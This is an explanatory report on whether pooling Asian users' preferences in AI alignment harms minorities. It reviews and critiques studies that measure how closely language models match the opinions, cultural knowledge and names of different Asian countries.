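Random guessing would be right half the time. Most of the minority's loss occurs as the ratio of majority to minority rises from 1:1 to 2:1, so pooling can hurt even a large minority. Simulated users probably have more uniform preferences than the members of any real nationality or religion, so the effect could be milder among real people.

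### How much users can lose on average

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) also examines how far pooled training can fall short for users as a whole. It scores each user's utility, meaning how much the user values an answer, from 0 to 1. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. With a distortion of 2, users could be getting half the average utility that was possible.

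If each user gives one anonymous comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

where β measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. When β is 1, a person comparing the best possible answer with the worst picks the better one 73 percent of the time, and the bound is 1.08. When β is 5, they pick it 99 percent of the time, and the bound rises to 2.5. More reliable raters make the problem worse, because someone who almost always picks the better answer gives no sign of how much better it is.

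Nash learning from human feedback reaches this bound. It trains a model to produce a mix of answers that no other mix beats, on average, in head-to-head comparisons. For large β, the worst case for RLHF and DPO is at least about twice as bad, and it can grow exponentially with β when a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. These figures describe the worst possible population, so they are not estimates of what users in Asia lose. If utilities are linear in a set of features, *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) derives bounds that do not grow with the number of possible answers.

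But average utility is itself a pooled measure, so a model can score well on it while serving a small country's users badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) note in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that the guarantee for Nash learning does not extend to groups within the population.

### When the model knows the user's group

The pooling identity applies to a model that gives everyone the same distribution. A model that is given the user's group can use a separate Qₖ for each group, and if every Qₖ matches its Pₖ, the loss between groups is zero. In the preference example, the model would have separate reward gaps of +0.85 and −1.39 instead of the useless gap of zero.

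Any differences within the groups remain, and the same identity applies to them. Treating Taiwanese adults under 35 and older Taiwanese adults alike on same-sex marriage loses 0.07 nats, almost as much as the 0.08 nats lost by treating all twelve Asian places alike. Knowing that a user is Taiwanese therefore gives limited help on this topic, although it helps a lot to know that a user is Indonesian.

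People also belong to several groups at once. A developer who records ten yes-or-no memberships, such as being Muslim or living in a city, could face 1,024 combinations, most with very little data. Brodkey and colleagues designed an algorithm that learns from one comparison per user and handles overlapping groups together. With enough data, it matches the best worst-case guarantee for every listed group at the same time. The amount of data it needs rises only slowly with the number of groups, but halving the size of the smallest group doubles it.

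The researchers tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning without group information (1 is ideal). Coffee preferences are very different from views on caste or sharia, but the ratings came from people and let the researchers measure utility directly. They also proved that group labels unrelated to preferences cannot improve the worst-case guarantee. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, the group's distortion approaches 1.

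A single policy can still make sense when group information is available. Shirali and colleagues mention questions on which a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

### When pooling gives better estimates

The best argument for pooling is that giving each group its own answers requires estimating what each group wants, and estimates from a few people are unreliable. Suppose a researcher wants to know a group's average answer and has random samples of n people from the group and N people from the whole pool, which includes the group. If answers within each group have variance σ², the group's own sample average has an expected squared error of σ²/n.

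The pooled average has a smaller random error, σ²/N, but it estimates the wrong quantity. If the group's true average is a distance d from the pool's, the expected squared error is d² + σ²/N. Pooling therefore gives the better estimate when

d² < σ²/n − σ²/N.

For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is fairly even, σ² is about 0.25, which gives these limits:

| People in the group | People in the pool | Pooling helps if the group is within |
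|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 22 points |
| 25 | 1,000 | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1.1 points |

The first row has about as many people as there were Filipinos (four) among the 19 labellers who answered OpenAI's demographic survey. If those four had been a random sample of Filipinos, the average of all 19 labellers would have been a better guide to Filipino opinion than the average of the four, unless the difference was over 22 points. The last row applies to a pool of Thailand and Cambodia with 1,000 respondents each. If Pew's percentages are exact, each country is 1 point from their joint average on the importance of religion, so pooling improves the estimates very slightly. On same-sex marriage each is 1.5 points away, so pooling makes them worse. Pooling even two similar neighbours therefore has little benefit for national samples of ordinary size, but it could well improve an estimate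 for an ethnic minority with 25 respondents.

The relative sizes of the groups also matter. *Model-sharing Games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020) analyses organisations, such as hospitals, that can combine their models without sharing raw data. In its example, the noise variance is 10 and the variance between organisations' true averages is 1. Three organisations with 5 samples each cut their expected error from 2 to 1.3 by pooling. With 25 samples each, pooling doubles the error from 0.4 to 0.8. If two have 5 samples and the third has 25, the small ones do best by pooling only with each other, because the large one would dominate the average. By the same reasoning, two small Asian countries may gain more from pooling with each other than from joining a pool of mostly Indian data.

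A similar threshold exists for trained models. *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) proves that when groups differ by less than a certain amount, no method can beat a single shared model by more than a constant factor. Above that amount, the same is true of training a separate model for each group. The proof requires a kind of smooth, bowl-shaped loss function that large neural networks do not have, and constant factors can matter in practice, so partial pooling may beat both. The paper also suggests a practical approach that does not depend on the proof: train both ways, test both on new data and keep whichever makes fewer errors. To protect small groups, a developer would have to run that test separately on each group's data.

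## How models' answers compare with those of Asian publics

*Mind the Gap*, by a team at three Indian institutes, is the most direct comparison of language models with Asian publics. It uses Pew's three surveys of Asian publics, which cover twelve of the thirteen places in the earlier table on religion and same-sex marriage, all but mainland China. It compares five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-Mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.2, and Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral.

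Pew's interviewers worked in local languages, but the public files give the questions only in English. The researchers therefore recruited translators online, about 70 percent of them native speakers, at a total cost of 125 dollars. Several translators worked on some of the questions and settled disagreements by discussion or through a senior reviewer. Their agreement was 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then asked the models the questions for each place in English and at least one local language. For India, the only local language was Hindi, so the results do not show how the models answer in Tamil or Bengali.

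The researchers recorded the probability that each model gave to each option and compared it with people's answers, weighted to represent each population.

### Representativeness and Hellinger distance

The study's main score is representativeness, a measure first used on American opinion polls. It depends on the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one answer distribution into another. Moving 10 percent of the answers from "strongly agree" to "agree" adds 0.1 to the distance, and moving them two options along adds 0.2. For a set of questions,

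R = (1/|S|) Σ [1 − W(M, H) / (N − 1)],

where |S| is the number of questions, M and H are the model's and the people's answer distributions for a question, W is the Wasserstein distance between them and N is the number of options. The greatest possible distance is N − 1, so the score always lies between 0 and 1.

The Hellinger distance takes no account of the order of the options:

Hellinger(P, Q) = √[½ Σ (√P(i) − √Q(i))²].

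The measure is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The researchers also report the Jensen–Shannon divergence, scaled so that its maximum is 1.

The measures can disagree. Take the earlier example, in which people's answers split 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree":

| Model's answers | Representativeness (higher is better) | Hellinger distance (lower is better) |
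|---|---|---|
| Always "strongly agree" | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Always "agree" | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 25 percent on each option | 0.83 | 0.17 |

Always answering "agree" gives the better representativeness score because "agree" is nearer the middle of the scale, but it gives a worse Hellinger distance because fewer people chose it. The last row shows that representativeness can be high even for a model that spreads its answers evenly regardless of the question, which still scores 0.83.

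### Religious and other questions

GPT-4o-Mini scored 95.2 percent for representativeness on non-religious questions and 90.2 percent on religious ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.6 and 89.9 percent. The researchers conclude that models match Asian opinion well on broad social issues but consistently fail to match it on religion.

Their more detailed results give this conclusion less support:

| Topic | GPT-4o-Mini (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) |
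|---|---|---|
| Government and politics | 95.2 | 94.6 |
| Other non-religious questions | 92.8 | 89.5 |
| Demographic questions (age, gender, education and so on) | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| Religion | 90.2 | 89.9 |

*Mind the Gap* describes religion as the lowest category, but GPT-4o-Mini does worse on demographic questions and Gemini does slightly worse on the other non-religious ones. The headline figures for non-religious questions are identical to the figures for government and politics, the models' best topic. An average over all the non-religious topics would have to be lower, so the five-point gap between religious and non-religious questions seems to compare religion with government and politics alone. GPT-4o-Mini scores 2.6 points higher on the other non-religious questions than on religion.

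The divergences do not show a clear failure on religion either. GPT-4o-Mini's divergences barely differ between religious and non-religious questions, and Gemini's are about 0.02 lower (better) on religious ones. The sorting was also crude, because a question counted as religious only if it contained the word "religion" or "religious", so one about karma or sharia could be counted as non-religious.

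All of these scores pool Asian publics, and the paper has no table by country. An average weighted by respondents would mostly reflect Indian answers, because India supplied more than half of the interviews. An average that counts places equally can hide just as much variation. For example, a model that put support for same-sex marriage at 45 percent everywhere would average 0.85 across the twelve places, but it would score 1.00 in Taiwan and Singapore and 0.60 in Indonesia, where 5 percent are in favour. The researchers have published their code, so a breakdown by country should be possible, but it would need care because Pew's three surveys did not ask all the same questions.

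### Prompts in local languages

The closest thing to a country result is a table of three cases in which the researchers switched the prompt from English to a local language:

| Model and place | Representativeness | Jensen–Shannon divergence, English → local | Hellinger distance, English → local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, Sri Lanka (Sinhala) | 0.96 | 0.47 → 0.32 | 0.49 → 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2, Taiwan (Chinese) | 0.95 | 0.88 → 0.81 | 0.86 → 0.86 |
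| Mistral 7B, South Korea (Korean) | 0.91 | 0.53 → 0.48 | 0.48 → 0.48 |

Sinhala prompts helped Gemma a lot by one measure but very little by the other. The researchers call the benefit of local languages consistent, but they also write that gaps sometimes grow in those languages. They found that telling a model it was a citizen of a particular country could also help.

Each row pairs a different model with a different place, so the very high divergence for Taiwan could mean either that Taiwanese opinion is hard to match or that this version of Llama is poor. It has one billion parameters, compared with Gemma's twelve billion. Separating the two explanations would require testing every model on every place.

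The Taiwan row also combines near-perfect representativeness with an almost complete mismatch, which cannot both be true of the same ordinary questions. The Hellinger distance is 0.86, and the share of the model's probability on the wrong options is at least the square of that, or 74 percent. All of that probability has to move by at least one option, so the Wasserstein distance is at least 0.74. On four-option questions, representativeness could then be no higher than 1 − 0.74/3, or 0.75. A score of 0.95 would require questions with about 16 options. The most likely explanation is that the representativeness scores cover non-religious questions, on which the researchers report more than 0.91 for these models, while the divergences cover religious ones. If so, Llama's score of 0.95 doesn't measure its fit with Taiwanese opinion on religion, which may be very poor.

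### Stereotypes and cultural norms

The team also tested GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on existing collections of questions about stereotypes and norms. The most useful for the question of pooling is IndiBias, which covers Indian identities. A model reads positive and negative scenarios about members of a religious group and picks the more plausible ones. The researchers turned its choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, and subtracted each group's positive rating from its negative one. Above zero, the model finds negative descriptions of the group relatively plausible. GPT-4o-Mini's results were:

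| Group | Negative minus positive rating |
|---|---|
| Shia Muslims | +28.9 |
| Sunni Muslims | +23.3 |
| Jains | +16.8 |
| Parsis | +16.5 |
| Buddhists | +4.3 |
| Baha'is | +4.1 |
| Bohra Muslims | −1.2 |
| Christians | −5.0 |
| Sikhs | −9.3 |
| Sufis | −10.1 |
| Hindus | −13.0 |

The Hindu majority does best, but the model does not treat all minorities badly, since Sikhs and Christians also score below zero. The scores of the four Muslim groups span almost the full range of the table. Their average, about +10, would suggest a mild bias against Muslims in general, but it fits none of the four groups. The differences are modest, since a lead of 29 points on the usual Elo scale means winning about 54 percent of contests.

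CrowS-Pairs consists of paired sentences that differ in the group they mention and covers stereotypes familiar in the United States. The researchers translated the religious items and asked models which sentence in each pair was more socially acceptable. GPT-4o-Mini picked the less stereotyped one about 92 percent of the time in all six languages, compared with about 68 percent for Gemini. Roughly half of Gemini's shortfall came from unusable replies, and it picked the less stereotyped sentence in about 81 percent of its usable ones. Because the test covers American stereotypes, a model could do well on it in Vietnamese and still repeat Vietnamese stereotypes.

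KoBBQ is a bias benchmark adapted for South Korea. Some of its questions give too little information to answer, and the correct response is to say so. Others include the missing fact. GPT-4o-Mini answered 61 percent of the first kind correctly and 96 percent of the second. The researchers treat this as evidence that more specific prompts reduce bias. A simpler explanation is that questions that include the fact are easier, and that the model often picks an answer when the question doesn't support one.

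In ThaiCLI, GPT-4o graded models' answers to questions about Thai culture on a scale from 1 to 10, giving GPT-4o-Mini 8.10 and Gemini 7.52. The judge and the top-scoring model are both from OpenAI, which may have raised that model's score. Each question also has only one approved answer. One question asks the model to describe how people mock monks in Thailand, and the approved answer is that no Thai has ever done so. This answer expresses an ideal of respect, but it can hardly be true of 70 million people. A model that gives it earns a high score for Thailand, even if Thais who are less devout or not Buddhist would have preferred a different answer.

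### One set of answers for 66 publics

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) provides the country scores missing from *Mind the Gap*. It compares eight models' answers with those of people in the 66 countries and territories in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. The study applied the same representativeness formula as *Mind the Gap* to 144 opinion questions, but asked the models to write out the percentage of people who would choose each option, so the two studies' scores are not directly comparable.

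In the basic test, the prompt was in English and named no country. Each model gave one set of answers, which the researchers compared with those of all 66 publics. The pooling identity describes this situation. If a model scores lower for Vietnam than for Japan, it is because Vietnamese and Japanese people answered differently. The score does not measure how much the model knows about either country.

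DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, came closest to the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895), followed by Slovakia, Mongolia, Northern Ireland and Canada. It was furthest from Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788), and next furthest from Libya, Bangladesh, Jordan and China. Mongolia was the only Asian country among the six best matches, while four of the six worst were Asian. Across the models, Thailand was among the better matches, while India and Indonesia tended to score low.

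Liu and colleagues give exact scores for four Asian countries and Germany in a separate part of the study, where the figures differ slightly from the main ranking:

| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 0.828 | 0.845 | 0.866 | 0.846 |
| Japan | 0.802 | 0.844 | 0.874 | 0.842 |
| China | 0.782 | 0.815 | 0.835 | 0.812 |
| Vietnam | 0.802 | 0.818 | 0.811 | 0.809 |
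| Average of these four | 0.803 | 0.830 | 0.847 | 0.827 |
| Germany | 0.799 | 0.847 | 0.883 | 0.841 |

Averaged over the eight models, alignment scores for South Korea and Japan are about the same as Germany's, and those for China and Vietnam are about three points lower. With GPT-5, Japan and Vietnam are six points apart, while Germany is four points above the Asian average. A range across several countries will often exceed a difference between averages, so the similar scores of Germany, South Korea and Japan are better evidence that a label such as "Asian" does not predict whether a country will score high or low.

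The table also shows that the Asian average rose from 0.830 with GPT-4 to 0.847 with GPT-5. Japan gained three points, but Vietnam's score fell slightly, perhaps by chance. A developer who tracked only the average would have reported progress in Asia without noticing that Vietnam's score had not improved.

Changing the prompt to the local language raised the average score by 2.8 points for Vietnam, 2.4 for China, 2.3 for Japan and 0.8 for South Korea. Naming the country in an English prompt also raised scores. With GPT-5, the gain was six points for China but only two for Vietnam. Where countries share a language, prompts in it may blend their opinions. Liu and colleagues suspect that this happens with Spanish, and it could also happen with Chinese in *Mind the Gap*, which uses the language for Hong Kong, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore.

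The researchers also compared each country's answers with the average across all 66, which they propose as an ideal target for a model. Aya 23, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 did not match any country better than this average did. GPT-5 came within two points of the average's score in six places, including Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The average can therefore match a public better than a model's default answers do, but it still poorly fits countries whose answers are far from it.

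### Why Mongolia scores so high

Liu and colleagues were surprised that Mongolia was among DeepSeek-R1's best matches, since few people write in Mongolian online. They suggested that the model had learned indirectly from regional media or from texts in other languages.

*Speak vs. Know* (2026) gives a simpler explanation. When it tests another model, OLMo 3.1, on the same survey, Mongolia ranks second of the 66. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options, so a model that hedges will match them even if it has learned nothing about Mongolia.

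Indonesia shows the opposite effect. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 25 percent to each of four options for the importance of religion. It scores 1.00 against a public whose answers are spread evenly, but about 0.51 against Indonesians, 98 percent of whom choose "very important", even though its answer is equally uninformative in both cases. Country scores therefore partly measure how much a country's people agree, and a low score for a country with a strong consensus may just mean that the model spread its probability across the options.

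### Advice on personal dilemmas

People mostly ask assistants for help rather than for answers to survey questions. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested the advice of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten dilemmas for users from ten countries, four of them Asian. In one dilemma, the eldest child has a job offer abroad while ageing parents struggle at home. In another, the user's family is already planning a marriage to someone the user feels nothing for.

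Two other language models rated each of the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a figure for the country's values, taken from the World Values Survey. A positive gap is meant to show that the advice was more individualist than the public. The average gap was +0.76. The paper reports gaps of +0.82 for India, −0.43 for Japan and +0.68 for Germany, and its tables imply about +1.16 for China, +0.54 for South Korea and +0.65 for the United States. China's gap is thus larger than India's, although the paper names Nigeria and India as having the largest.

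If these figures were sound, they would make a strong case against pooling the Asian countries. The average gap for the four Asian countries is +0.52, a little smaller than for the two Western ones. From that average, a reader could conclude that the advice suited Asians slightly better than Westerners, even though it was far too individualist for China and not individualist enough for Japan.

But the figures for national values are not sound. The paper relies on five survey questions and mislabels four of them, as the World Values Survey questionnaire shows:

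| Question number | Subject according to the audit | Actual subject |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Religion | Importance of religion |
| 31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women |
| 45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad |
| 71 | Authority | Confidence in the government |
| 75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |

The IHSN's survey catalogue describes question 45 in the same way. The audit therefore compares the advice on eight of the ten dilemmas with people's answers on a different subject. For example, when a woman's husband wants her to give up her career, the audit compares the advice she gets with how much confidence people in her country have in universities.

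The paper defines 1 and 5 as the most extreme answers possible. Japan scores exactly 5.00 for religion, which would mean that every Japanese respondent called religion "not at all important". Not all of them did, so the endpoints must be something else, perhaps the highest and lowest country scores.

Both errors affect the finding about Japan, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes in the models' training data. Japan's figure is 5.00 for four of the ten dilemmas, two based on religion and two on the question about authority. A reply cannot score above 5, so the gap on those four could not have been positive, whatever the models advised. The gap persists when the author leaves out three dilemmas about marriage and women's careers, but the two based on religion are still included in that check. The models may well stereotype Japan, but this audit does not show that they do.

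The ratings of the advice itself do not depend on the survey. Each figure here averages 30 replies:

| Country | Local language, country not named | Local language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |

These ratings differ clearly between Asia and the West. The ratings for all four Asian countries are lower than Germany's in every column, and lower than the 4.23 for the American baseline, in which users wrote in English without naming a country. India's ratings are well below those of the other three. Chinese, Japanese and South Korean users got similar advice, and the ratings for China and Japan are identical when users wrote in English and named their country. The models seem to treat East Asians much alike,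 although East Asian publics differ on many questions.

These ratings have weaknesses. The rating models' input included the user's country, so they may have scored the same words differently for an Indian and a German. The prompts were translated with Google Translate, and the two raters' scores were only moderately correlated (0.58). The ratings also don't show which advice people in these countries would have found useful.

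### Newer models

As of December 2026, the developers of all the models in these studies, including GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, have stronger ones. Older models such as GPT-4o-Mini are well out of date. No one appears to have published an audit that compares models from late 2026 with Asian publics country by country.

The the closest recent study, *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), covers Europe. It scores ten models by how closely their answers match those of individual survey respondents. Overall scores vary considerably by model, from 0.581 to 0.745, but the same groups tend to fall above or below each model's own average. If this is also true in Asia, newer models could raise every country's score without changing the order much. The three generations of OpenAI models only partly support this. China stayed below Japan and South Korea in all three, but Vietnam dropped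 from level with Japan to last.

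## Which Asian cultures models favour or know best

Survey questions measure the opinions a model expresses, not which countries it mentions when the prompt names none, or how accurately it answers factual questions about each one. A model could mention Japan most often even if it answered questions about Vietnam more accurately and gave survey answers closer to South Korea's. Showing that one country stands in for the rest of Asia therefore requires separate evidence for opinions, mentions and factual accuracy.

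### Japan as the default example

In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave eight models 1,320 short questions about culture in each of 24 languages. The questions, such as "What traditional dances exist?", covered subjects from etiquette to colonial history and named no country. The researchers told the models to answer briefly and choose a place themselves. GPT-4o-mini then listed the countries in each answer. It was right in 98 percent of the cases the researchers checked, but these were only in English, Spanish, Catalan and Basque, so its accuracy in Asian languages is unknown.

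About two thirds of the time, the models chose a country where the prompt's language is official. Apart from those choices, they mentioned Japan 13,261 times, the United States 9,518 times, India 3,940 times and China 3,908 times. Japan came first for five of the eight models and tied with the United States for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Command R, from the Canadian company Cohere, and GPT-4o-mini mentioned the United States more often than Japan.

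The table shows how often the models mentioned four countries per 100 answers, this time including countries where the prompt's language is official:

| Prompt language | Japan | United States | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 19 | 7 | 3 |
| Chinese | 20 | 14 | 6 | 45 |
| Japanese | 53 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Korean | 10 | 12 | 5 | 6 |
| Indonesian | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hindi | 1 | 1 | 70 | 1 |

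Even in English, the models mentioned Japan more than the United States. But they mentioned the United States more in 11 of the 23 languages other than Japanese. English, Chinese, Russian and Korean prompts account for 56 percent of Japan's 13,261 mentions. Someone in Jakarta who asks such a question will rarely get a Japanese example in Indonesian, but will get one about a quarter of the time in English.

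The ranking also varies by subject. Japan falls to third or fourth place on politics and history. South Korea, which the models seldom mention on most subjects, comes third on media and entertainment.

The amount of Japanese text online does not by itself explain why models mention Japan so often. Japanese makes up 5.2 percent of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that Fernandez de Landa and colleagues use as a guide to training data. Chinese has the same share, while German makes up 6.0 percent and Russian 6.1 percent. Yet averaged across languages other than the country's own, models mentioned Japan 577 times, China 170 times, Germany 92 times and Russia 33 times. Text about Japan in other languages could still be the cause, but the researchers did not measure it. They did find that prompts in languages with more online text drew answers about a wider range of countries (a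 rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect).

### How training changes the favourite

To find out when the preference arises, the researchers put the English questions to another eight models before and after post-training. They also tested OLMo, a family of open models whose developers publish the versions in between. The table counts mentions in response to the 1,320 questions:

| Model and stage | Japan | United States | India | China | No usable answer |
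|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight models, pretraining only | 148 | 299 | 146 | 70 | 243 |
| Average of eight models, after post-training | 341 | 343 | 92 | 97 | 13 |
| OLMo 3 7B, pretraining only | 35 | 186 | 43 | 27 | 608 |
| OLMo 3 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 395 | 212 | 97 | 26 | 85 |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | 478 | 171 | 89 | 19 | 41 |
| OLMo 2 7B, pretraining only | 64 | 97 | 84 | 76 | 109 |
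| OLMo 2 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 130 | 520 | 67 | 29 | 252 |
| OLMo 2 7B, final version | 163 | 566 | 79 | 34 | 53 |

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that the first clear signs of the preference appear after supervised fine-tuning, not during pretraining. In OLMo 3, for example, Japan's share of usable answers rose from 5 percent to 32 percent at that stage, and later training changed it much less.

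The other models fit less well. Before any post-training, they mentioned Japan as often as India, which has eleven times as many people. One of them, Llama 3.1 70B, already mentioned Japan more than any other country. In such models, post-training seems to have strengthened a preference from pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning does not always favour Japan, since it raised OLMo 2 7B's mentions of the United States more than fivefold. The example answers that developers use therefore probably matter a good deal, but the researchers did not examine them.

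The average number of mentions of China rose from 70 to 97 only because of three Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, whose average rose from 45 to 214. In the other five models, the average fell from 85 to 27. The researchers describe post-training as pushing models from every region towards the same few countries. That is true for Japan, but Alibaba's post-training also moved its models towards China.

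The comparison is imperfect because the pretrained models needed a prompt with worked examples, which named two countries, and the researchers discarded answers that repeated those countries. When they gave the same prompt to three finished OLMo models, Japan and the United States remained prominent, so the prompt format is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### What models know about eight countries

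A model can mention a country often without knowing much about it. *MMA-ASIA* tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions in ten languages. A team of two to five researchers from each of eight countries wrote 500 text questions and 500 image questions, then reworded the image questions so a model could answer them without the picture. Over 79 percent of the questions require a model to combine several facts.

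The table averages the scores of Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, using each model's best language for each country:

| Country | Text questions (%) | Image questions reworded as text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| India | 75 | 68 |
| Vietnam | 74 | 77 |
| South Korea | 72 | 77 |
| Mongolia | 70 | 55 |
| Indonesia | 56 | 55 |
| China | 53 | 48 |
| Japan | 51 | 67 |
| Singapore | 44 | 66 |

*MMA-ASIA* attributes South Korea's high scores to the worldwide popularity of its media, and Vietnam's to heavy use of social media there. It attributes the lower scores of China and India to their regional variety, and Mongolia's to a shortage of text. These explanations do not fit the scores on the text questions, where India scores highest and Mongolia is almost 20 points ahead of Japan, whose media are also popular worldwide. The amount of text does not explain the scores either, because Japanese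 and Chinese each have more than six times as much text in Common Crawl as Korean.

Differences in difficulty are a more likely cause. Both columns give the same models' scores on written questions about the same countries, yet Japan gains 16 points from one column to the other and Mongolia loses 15. Each country's team wrote its own questions, and nobody adjusted the sets to be equally hard. One Chinese question asks when officials first proposed using iron to rebuild a tower made famous by a Tang dynasty poem. A Korean one asks what destroyed the heart of the old capital in 1592, and one wrong option is the Korean War of the 1950s. Some questions also have two correct options, and a model has to pick both to score. The published examples of these are about China and Singapore, whose text questions have some of the lowest scores, but the paper does not report how common such questions are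 in each set.

Comparisons within a single country's set of questions avoid this problem. On the text questions about Mongolia, GPT-4o scored 69 percent in English and 55 percent in Mongolian. On those about China, it scored 50 percent in English and 36 percent in Chinese, while Gemini scored 45 percent in English and 54 percent in Chinese. The best language for asking about a country therefore depends on the model. Claude gave the same answer in English and Mongolian, right or wrong, to only 65 percent of the questions about Mongolia.

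A model can know the facts and still answer a question wrongly. The researchers broke each of 232 questions that Claude had missed into smaller ones. In 35 percent of cases, Claude answered all the smaller questions correctly and then got the original right. Correct answers can also mislead, because 5 to 20 percent of those from the three models in the table came with explanations that omitted or contradicted the knowledge the question required.

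The countries that models know best or mention most are not consistently the ones whose values their answers match most closely. Among the four Asian countries with exact figures in Liu and colleagues' study, GPT-5's survey answers were closest to Japan's and furthest from Vietnam's. Vietnam is near the top of both columns above, while Japan is next to last on the text questions. South Korea does well on knowledge and on survey fit, but models rarely choose it as an example. The studies used different models and the knowledge scores are rough, so an exact ranking would be unwise. Still, frequent mentions of Japan are not evidence that an assistant knows Japan best or shares Japanese values.

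### Asian names against Western ones

*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) examines how models handle names from Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese, Pakistani and Indian culture. Native speakers collected or checked 19,530 Asian and Western names of people, dishes, drinks, places, authors and sports clubs. The study also uses sentences from social media, each with a gap where a name had been. In one Korean sentence, the writer has to try something on a trip to Korea, so only a Korean dish or drink makes sense.

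The researchers paired each Asian name with a Western one and checked which the model rated more probable in the gap. Even when only an Asian name fitted, the models preferred the Western one in some pairs, usually 30 to 40 percent. A model choosing at random would do so in 50 percent. With English translations of the same sentences and names, the figure was between 40 and 70 percent. It also varied by the kind of name, from around 5 percent for food in Chinese and Urdu to almost 75 percent for authors in Japanese and Vietnamese.

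Another task was to find the name in a paragraph. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each model was with Asian names than with Western ones in the same paragraphs:

| Culture and language | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 | Aya Expanse | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | −1 | 0 | +3 | −1 |
| Japanese | +8 | +19 | +9 | +16 |
| Korean | +10 | +16 | +14 | +8 |
| Vietnamese | −14 | −14 | +3 | +4 |
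| Pakistani (Urdu) | −5 | −5 | 0 | +21 |
| Indian (Hindi) | +10 | +4 | +12 | +7 |
| Average | +1 | +3 | +7 | +9 |

On average, Llama handles Asian and Western names about equally well, but it does much worse with Vietnamese names and much better with Korean and Indian ones. Its results also differ widely between Indian languages. The researchers translated the same Indian names and paragraphs into four of them, and Llama found 95 percent of the names in Hindi but 76 percent in Malayalam.

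The amount of text seems a more plausible explanation here. Naous and colleagues could not see the models' training data, so they looked at each model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces. A tokenizer with many pieces in a language's script suggests that its developers had plenty of text in that script. Qwen covers the Chinese, Japanese and Korean scripts better than Llama and prefers Western names less often in those languages. Llama has better coverage of Hindi, Marathi, Urdu and Vietnamese, and does better in all four.

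This test compares two models on the same sentences, so it avoids the problem of unequal difficulty in *MMA-ASIA*. But the tokenizer may affect the score directly. The researchers multiply the probabilities of a name's pieces, so a name that the tokenizer splits into many pieces tends to look improbable, whatever culture it comes from. Overall, the amount of text seems to help explain how well a model works in a language, but not which country it tends to mention.

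*Camellia* compares each Asian culture only with the West, so a model that put a Japanese dish in a sentence about Korea would not lose any points. Since every name in the collection has an English translation, other researchers could use it to test whether models mix up Asian cultures in this way.

### China inside "East Asia"

More direct evidence that one country can stand in for its neighbours comes from inside a model. A model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers. Each number is usually involved in representing many unrelated ideas, so the list is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network trained to rewrite the list as a combination of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable theme, such as olive oil or British politics.

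In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 4,334 statements about the customs of 22 countries through three open models. They picked out the features whose activity was most informative about which country a statement described. Their detailed analysis covers Google's Gemma 2 9B and relies on automated descriptions of what each feature responds to.

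The researchers group China, Japan, South Korea and Thailand as East Asian. Ten features rank among the 50 strongest for all four countries, and the paper describes six of them. Four concern China or Chinese people, including places in China, and two concern Asia or Asians in general. None is specifically about Japan, South Korea or Thailand. A statement about a Thai custom therefore tends to activate features for Chinese places more than a statement about an average country would.

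In the paper's list of features most distinctive of single countries, India, China and Japan have entries from the model's later layers, where features capture richer themes such as cuisine and government, but South Korea and Thailand do not. This is only weak evidence that the model treats those two countries as generic, because Germany and the United Kingdom are missing too. The automated descriptions of features can also be wrong, and one of them says that a top feature for Thailand concerns African countries.

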